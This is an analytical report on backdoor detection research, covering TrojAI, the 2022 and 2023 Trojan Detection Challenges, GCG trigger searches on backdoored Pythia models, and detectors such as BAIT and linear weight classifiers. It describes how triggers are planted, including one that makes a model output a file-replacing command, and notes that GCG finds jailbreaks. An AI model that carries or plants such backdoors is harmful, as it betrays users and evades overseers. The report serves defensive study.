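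The most successful detectors used weight analysis. Exness took much the same approach as ICSI in TrojAI, training a simple regression model on summary statistics from each network's layers.

For example, suppose a network has five layers of 10,000 weights each. A classifier that read all 50,000 weights but had only 1,000 labelled networks to learn from would easily fit accidental patterns. If the team keeps only the mean, spread, minimum and maximum of each layer, the classifier reads just 20 numbers. It can then fairly easily learn any change that planting a backdoor regularly makes to them.

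Exness's method did well on the digit and CIFAR networks. In the final round, IUB fed the parameters into a more complex model, a deep network designed for time series. These results surprised Mazeika and colleagues, because a network has far more parameters than an image has pixels. They suggest that it may be difficult to plant a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the parameters.

However, the conditions were unusually favourable. Within each dataset, the organisers had produced the labelled and test networks in the same way and with the same design, so a detector could learn what a normal network looked like. The rules also let teams compare the test networks with one another, for example by clustering them. Someone who downloads a single model can do neither. Most winning teams also used different methods for different datasets. ICSI's detector did much worse on TrojAI's object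 detection models than on its small malware classifiers, so the near-perfect scores of 2022 may not carry over to larger models.

### The 2023 task: recovering triggers from a language model

The 2023 contest used openly available language models called Pythia, with 1.4 billion parameters in one subtrack and 6.9 billion in the other. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each model, ten for each of 100 target texts. In one case, a harmless-looking sentence about investing in a company made the model produce a command that replaces a system file. If a program passed the model's output straight to a computer's command line, the command would run.

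Teams received the parameters of both the backdoored model and the original one, all 100 target texts, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to recover the 800 triggers for the other 80. In the contest's red-teaming track, teams had to automate the search for prompts that make safety-trained Llama 2 models misbehave. According to Hugging Face's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* page, a member of the contest's account also co-wrote HarmBench, a benchmark for such attacks, but a shared author does not establish that the track led to HarmBench.

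The Center for AI Safety counted more than 125 teams and 3,400 submissions across the whole contest. The trigger recovery rankings list far fewer entries, 16 for the larger model and 26 for the smaller one, according to an entrant's account, *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*. In a notice to entrants, *TDC 2023 Update*, Mazeika (2023) promised a summary paper, but much of the available detail comes from Maloyan and colleagues and from one of the winning teams. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes how that team came first on the smaller model and second on the larger. Maloyan and colleagues draw on this post, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

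### Producing the target and matching the trigger

The organisers gave each entry two scores between 0 and 1 and ranked teams by the average. Both scores use BLEU, a standard measure of similarity between two texts. It counts the short sequences, usually of up to four words or word parts, that the texts share, and penalises a text that is too short.

One score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate, measured whether submitted triggers worked. The organisers gave each trigger to the model, let the model continue with its most likely text and compared that text with the target.

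The other score, called recall, measures whether the team found the planted triggers. For each target it is

recall = average over planted triggers y of [highest BLEU(x, y) over submitted triggers x]

The organisers then averaged this over all the targets. Suppose a hypothetical target has two planted triggers. If the closest submission to one has a BLEU score of 0.3 and the closest to the other has 0.1, the recall for that target is 0.2.

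The winning team on the smaller model scored 0.987 for producing the targets but only 0.167 for recall, an average of 0.577. Other leading teams had a similar gap. Straznickas and colleagues report that nobody exceeded 17% on recall, which is only slightly above the score of about 14% to 16% for random text. Random text scores this high because teams could submit 20 triggers for each target, and some share short phrases with the planted triggers by chance.

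The winners used a search called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) to make the models produce the targets. GCG can also find jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety training. It starts with a string of tokens, uses gradients to choose promising replacements, tests a sample of them and keeps the best. Maloyan and colleagues list a score of only 0.068 for the method's public code, partly because the organisers had trained the models to resist such searches. The winners tuned the search and focused it on the part of the target text that the model was least likely to produce. The tuning cut the average time to force a target from 120 seconds to 17 on one graphics card.

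### Why the searches found the wrong triggers

Most of the strings the teams found were unintended triggers. The organisers had planted only ten triggers for each target. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible strings of ten tokens, and many others can also make the model produce the target text. A search that tests only whether a string produces the target can't distinguish these from the planted triggers.

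Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting GCG at known planted triggers. The search would stay at a trigger if no nearby string made the target more likely. In the smaller model used for the final test, it stayed at only about 33% of the triggers and moved from the rest to nearby strings that made the target more likely. In the practice model that the organisers had released earlier, it stayed at only 5.5%. The organisers had trained the final models further to make the planted triggers stand out, which helped but did not solve the problem. The winners also tried other search objectives meant to favour the planted triggers, without success.

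Straznickas and colleagues did find one unexpected trace of the planted backdoors. Searching for a trigger for one target went much faster if the search started from the planted trigger for an unrelated target, and sometimes took only one to three steps. They suspect that the different backdoors had become connected inside the model, but did not establish how. This shortcut requires at least one known trigger, which a defender would not normally have.

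### Recovering a trigger is not the same as detecting a backdoor

Every team knew that its model had backdoors, and none had to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. The low recall scores therefore do not show that deciding whether a language model has a backdoor is as hard as recovering the exact triggers. Straznickas and colleagues expect it to be much easier.

Detectors can identify a backdoored model without recovering its trigger. For image classifiers, Neural Cleanse could do this, and the best detector in the 2022 challenge was almost perfect although no team located the triggers accurately. For language models, BAIT did well in a small TrojAI round without looking for the trigger.

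Unintended triggers can still make detection harder. If a search can find strings that make a clean model produce a harmful command, finding one for a suspect model is not evidence of a backdoor. A detector would have to show that the command is unusually easy to produce, perhaps by comparing the suspect model with a clean one. The teams had the original Pythia models and could have made this comparison, but a real defender may have no clean copy and usually won't know which target texts to test.

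## How much did TrojAI, academic research and the contests share?

The winners of the 2022 contest relied largely on trigger inversion and weight analysis, the two approaches that also dominated TrojAI. This is partly because some of the same people worked on both the contest and TrojAI.

### The same researchers in different roles

TrojAI's closest ties were to academic research, because the program hired academics who already worked on backdoors. Shiqing Ma and Xiangyu Zhang had co-written the Trojaning Attack and ABS. Reese and colleagues list Ma, at the University of Massachusetts, and Zhang, at Purdue, as performers. So when the Purdue group reported that K-Arm was faster than ABS, it was comparing two of its own methods.

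The organisers of the 2022 contest had also done early academic work. Bo Li and Dawn Song co-wrote the 2017 paper on blended triggers, one of the two kinds of trigger the contest used. Bo Li and two other organisers, Xiaojun Xu and Huichen Li, helped to invent MNTD, one of three older detectors that the contest used for comparison. Another, ABS, came from future TrojAI performers, and the third, Neural Cleanse, came from neither group.

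Zihao Wang and Di Tang helped write both the contest paper and TrojAI's final report, but none of the 11 organisers helped write the report. The contest paper (Mazeika and colleagues) lists Wang with an Indiana University email address and Tang with a private one. The final report (Reese and colleagues) lists researchers with both names at Indiana University Bloomington. The winning team in the evasion track was called Di Tang, and it shared first place in the final round with a team called IUB, TrojAI's abbreviation for the same university.

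The evidence about Purdue is less complete. The PurdueRutgers team used K-Arm and PixelBackdoor, both from the Purdue group, but the contest paper does not name the team's members and has no Purdue performer among its authors. In 2023 Song and Zhang co-wrote a paper on backdoors in reinforcement learning, which TrojAI lists among its publications. The paper shows the two groups were in contact, but it came out too late to have shaped the 2022 contest.

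### Who used whose models

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2022 contest as similar in form to a TrojAI round but independently developed. The contest did not reuse TrojAI's models.

The TrojAI and contest models differ in ways that affect detectors. TrojAI's test team made most of its image and text models by fine-tuning standard pretrained networks for a particular task. The contest's organisers trained clean networks from random weights, then backdoored some of them with further training that penalised any departure from a normal network. The contest also used a single network design for each set of images, while one TrojAI text round combined three tasks with three designs.

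TrojAI kept its test models hidden during a round but later released some of them with their labels. The contest's organisers published all the networks but, as of 2024, had released labels for only the training set. Anyone evaluating a new detector on the contest's networks therefore has to set aside some of the training networks for testing, and the score cannot be compared directly with the official ones.

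TrojAI's researchers used material from both contests. Peraton tested a detector on the 2022 networks. The Purdue group used target texts from the 2023 contest to test BAIT, its detector for language models. The group fine-tuned 110 language models and planted backdoors in half of them. Each backdoor needed two trigger phrases, one in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the other in the user's message. The group also tested BAIT on TrojAI's own models and on three closed OpenAI models, which the group fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted search methods, including GCG, which the winners of the 2023 contest had used to make models produce target texts.

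### Did TrojAI's datasets become a standard?

Outside researchers began using TrojAI's data almost immediately. In July 2020, a month after the first round opened, program adviser Taylor Kulp-McDowall told the program's mailing list about *Odyssey*, a University of Central Florida paper that used some of the data (Kulp-McDowall, 2020, *TrojAI in the News!*). *Odyssey* also introduced a collection of more than 3,000 models and an accompanying detector.

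In a later example, program manager Kristopher Reese told SIGNAL Media that the Alan Turing Institute, which was not part of TrojAI, had presented a kind of firewall for reinforcement learning models that it developed using the program's data. Reese was probably referring to *Deep Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Black Hat, 2024), a talk at a security conference. The podcast On Location With Sean Martin And Marco Ciappelli (2024) introduced one of the speakers, Vas Mavroudis, as a scientist at the institute.

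Reese and colleagues go further and call the program's datasets "a standard in AI safety research", though in the same chapter they admit that they had hoped for more engagement from outside researchers. Both statements could be true, since researchers can download the models without entering a round. TrojAI's collection was one of several useful resources, but there is little evidence that it was the standard one. Both examples come from people who worked for the program, and neither shows how many others used the data. Several outside projects, including the contests and, in part, *Odyssey*, built their own models.

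### One detector on both collections

Peraton's detector, a linear weight classifier, allows the most direct comparison between TrojAI and the 2022 contest. IARPA funded the work. Huster and colleagues asked whether a flat boundary could separate the weights of clean models from those of backdoored ones. They treat each weight as a coordinate, so a network with a million weights is a point in a space of a million dimensions. The estimated probability that a model with weights x has a backdoor is

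p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b)))

Here w contains one coefficient for each weight and b is a constant. Training on labelled models sets both. This is ordinary logistic regression, but a network may have hundreds of millions of weights, so most of the method consists of preparing them and discarding nearly all of them:

1. Subtract the weights of the pretrained network that all the models started from, if there is one. This leaves only the changes made by later training.
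2. Divide the values in each layer by their standard deviation, so that differences in overall scale matter less.
3. Train a small classifier on each layer separately and keep the 25 layers that work best on models left out of training.
4. Measure how well each remaining weight separates the models by itself, and keep the 1,000 weights whose AUROC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction.

The defender then trains the final classifier on those 1,000 weights. Each network design needs its own classifier because the positions of the weights must match.

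A simpler test is to look for unusually large weights, on the theory that a backdoored model must react strongly to a small trigger. Huster and colleagues tried this on TrojAI's September 2022 image round, and the average size of the weights predicted backdoors no better than guessing. A classifier given the size of the weights in each layer separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights did contain evidence of the backdoors that the overall average missed.

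The full method scored between 0.89 and 1.00 in five of the six TrojAI rounds for which Huster and colleagues report leaderboard results. In the September 2022 round it scored 0.99, while the next best method scored 0.96. Huster's team used the same method in every round, while other teams generally adapted theirs to each one. But the full method did about as well as guessing on the contest's digit and traffic sign networks.

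### Why sorting the weights helped in one collection and not the other

Huster and colleagues attribute this failure mainly to the order of the neurons. Suppose a layer has three neurons with one incoming weight each, and training gives them the weights 0.9, −0.2 and 0.4. A second network, starting from different random weights, might learn the same three neurons in the order 0.4, 0.9, −0.2. If its connections to the next layer follow the same reordering, the two networks behave identically. But a classifier that compares them position by position would compare 0.9 with 0.4 in the first position.

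Sorting each layer's weights from smallest to largest solves this problem, because both networks then produce the same list, −0.2, 0.4, 0.9. If planting a backdoor tends to enlarge a layer's largest weight, the change always appears in the last position.

Models that start from the same pretrained network don't have this problem, because their neurons mostly stay in place during further training. Sorting their weights can therefore destroy useful evidence. Suppose a backdoor lowers the first weight from 0.9 to 0.4 and raises the third from 0.4 to 0.9. Comparing the unsorted weights shows two large changes, but the sorted list is unchanged.

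The results broadly fit this account. The table shows the AUROC that Huster and colleagues report for each group of models.

| Collection | Models | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2022 contest | Handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 2022 contest | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2022 contest | CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2022 contest | Traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI, September 2022 | MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
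| TrojAI, September 2022 | ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI, September 2022 | Vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The contest scores come from repeated trials, not from the official test. In each trial, Huster and colleagues held out a tenth of the 250 labelled networks for each set of images.

Some results don't fit the explanation. The CIFAR-100 networks also started from random weights, yet the classifier separated them perfectly without sorting. TrojAI's reinforcement learning models started from random weights too, and sorting did not help in either round. The score stayed at 1.00 in one and fell from 0.89 to 0.87 in the other.

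It is also unclear how much sorting hurt performance in the September 2022 round. The sorted version scored 0.99 on TrojAI's leaderboard for the whole round, well above its scores for the separate designs, and Huster and colleagues do not explain the difference. A 2023 question answering round gives stronger evidence of harm, since the leaderboard score fell from 0.97 to 0.81.

The classifier did worst in the February 2023 object detection round, where the test models differed from the training models and had different triggers. It scored 0.52, while the best rival, Purdue's ODSCAN, scored 0.93. But the classifier can work on triggers it wasn't trained on. Huster and colleagues also trained 400 small networks on pictures of clothing, with two kinds of trigger. When they trained the sorted classifier on one kind and tested it on the other, it scored between 0.83 and 1.00. The TrojAI round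 also varied the images and network designs, which may be why it was so much harder.

The method generally needs about 50 labelled models of the right design. In the TrojAI text round with three tasks and three designs, the training set had only about 23 models for each combination. Many of the classifiers did poorly until Huster and colleagues added models from the released test set, which raised the average to 0.77.

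### Similar ideas without a documented link

Some methods in TrojAI and the contest look related, but no source shows that one came from the other. For example, in the contest's final round, the IUB team applied a time series network to the weights themselves. Reese and colleagues describe an Indiana University detector for TrojAI that feeds statistics of the weights into InceptionTime, a deep time series network. The team may well have used InceptionTime in both, but Mazeika and colleagues do not name the network used in the contest.

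TrojAI and the contest also took similar approaches to evading detectors. For TrojAI, the Indiana group studied why some backdoors are harder to find than others. It treated the ordinary and backdoored tasks as two probability distributions over inputs and outputs, and argued that a backdoor is harder to detect when the distributions are close. In the ideal case, they differ only in the extra probability that the backdoored distribution gives to inputs with the trigger. The contest's organisers followed a similar principle when they penalised backdoored networks for differing from clean ones.

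Di Tang co-wrote a 2022 paper on the Indiana theory, and the Di Tang team won the contest's evasion track that year. This makes a connection plausible, but the contest paper does not describe the team's method.

### Who cited whom

In their introduction, Mazeika and colleagues credit TrojAI with having "pushed the boundaries of trojan detection", but they give no reference for the program itself. Their reference list does include at least four papers by researchers who worked for TrojAI: PICCOLO, K-Arm, PixelBackdoor and a method that looks for unusual patterns of connection between neurons. They used PICCOLO's results to help argue for building harder backdoors. A search for papers that cite TrojAI by name would miss this influence.

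Reese and colleagues treat the contests similarly. They cite the 2023 contest as the source of BAIT's target texts, but describe Peraton's tests on the 2022 contest's networks without citing that contest. They also used work by two of the organisers, Hendrycks, who was first author of MMLU, and Andy Zou, who was first author of the GCG paper. A backdoored model had to score above 38% on MMLU to enter the April 2024 language model round.

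The program's staff also followed new academic papers. In August 2020, Kulp-McDowall sent the mailing list *New & Relevant AI Trojan Papers* (2020), which summarized a detector that needs little data and an attack on language models. TrojAI's first text round came seven months later, but the email is not evidence that the attack affected the round's design.

Reese told SIGNAL Media that the performers and test teams had produced slightly more than 150 publications. The final report lists 127, and the sources do not explain the difference. Either number overstates the program's output on backdoors, because the list includes papers on topics such as the causes of self-driving car accidents and compressing neural networks. A publication count also does not show whether other researchers used the work. A mention of TrojAI may not show this either. In 2020, a news article about a new attack from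 Texas A&M University linked to TrojAI only to show that government agencies were interested in the problem.

### After the 2023 challenge

Members of TrojAI's test team entered another open contest, the 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. This contest tested whether people could recognise a trigger from the images that a search method produced. All the teams worked on the same image classifier, which had 16 backdoors, 12 of them known to the entrants. The triggers included patches, style changes such as a wood grain texture, and ordinary objects such as a fork. The organisers showed the images to 100 people, who tried to pick the trigger from eight options.

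The test team's method, FEUD, first searches for a patch that produces the target class, while steering away from that class's ordinary features. An image captioning model then describes the patch in words. Finally, a diffusion model, which generates realistic images, uses the patch and the description to draw a clearer picture.

FEUD had the second-highest average recognition rate among the entrants. Its average on the 12 known backdoors was about 45%, compared with 12.5% for guessing, but people recognised the clownfish patch 92% of the time and the elephant skin texture only 5%. A stronger backdoor was not necessarily easier to recognise. The fork trigger had an attack success rate of only 31%, yet 85% of people identified it, while only 17% identified the strawberry patch, which had a success rate of 92%.

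SRI's later work for TrojAI connected backdoor detection with another academic subject, how language models memorise their training data. A model with a planted target text has learned to produce it after one particular phrase, so SRI's method compares how likely an ending is after a given beginning with how likely it is in general. In an invented example, a sentence with a probability of 0.001 overall and 0.9 after a certain phrase is suspicious because the phrase makes it 900 times as likely. A common sentence would not be suspicious, because it is likely after many phrases.

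The method's score is the probability of the whole sequence times the logarithm of this ratio. It had an AUROC of 1.00 in the small April 2024 round. SRI also tried the score on a public benchmark for extracting memorised training data, where it improved slightly on existing methods.

Academic researchers built their own resources for language models, including BackdoorLLM, which Reese and colleagues describe as one of the first benchmarks for backdoor attacks on these models. It provides a common set of tools for planting backdoors by poisoning the training data, changing the weights, steering the model's internal activity or manipulating its written reasoning. BackdoorLLM reports that even a backdoor that often fails can make a model much easier to jailbreak. TrojAI's April 2024 round excluded such weak backdoors because it admitted a backdoored model only if every trigger worked more than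 95% of the time.
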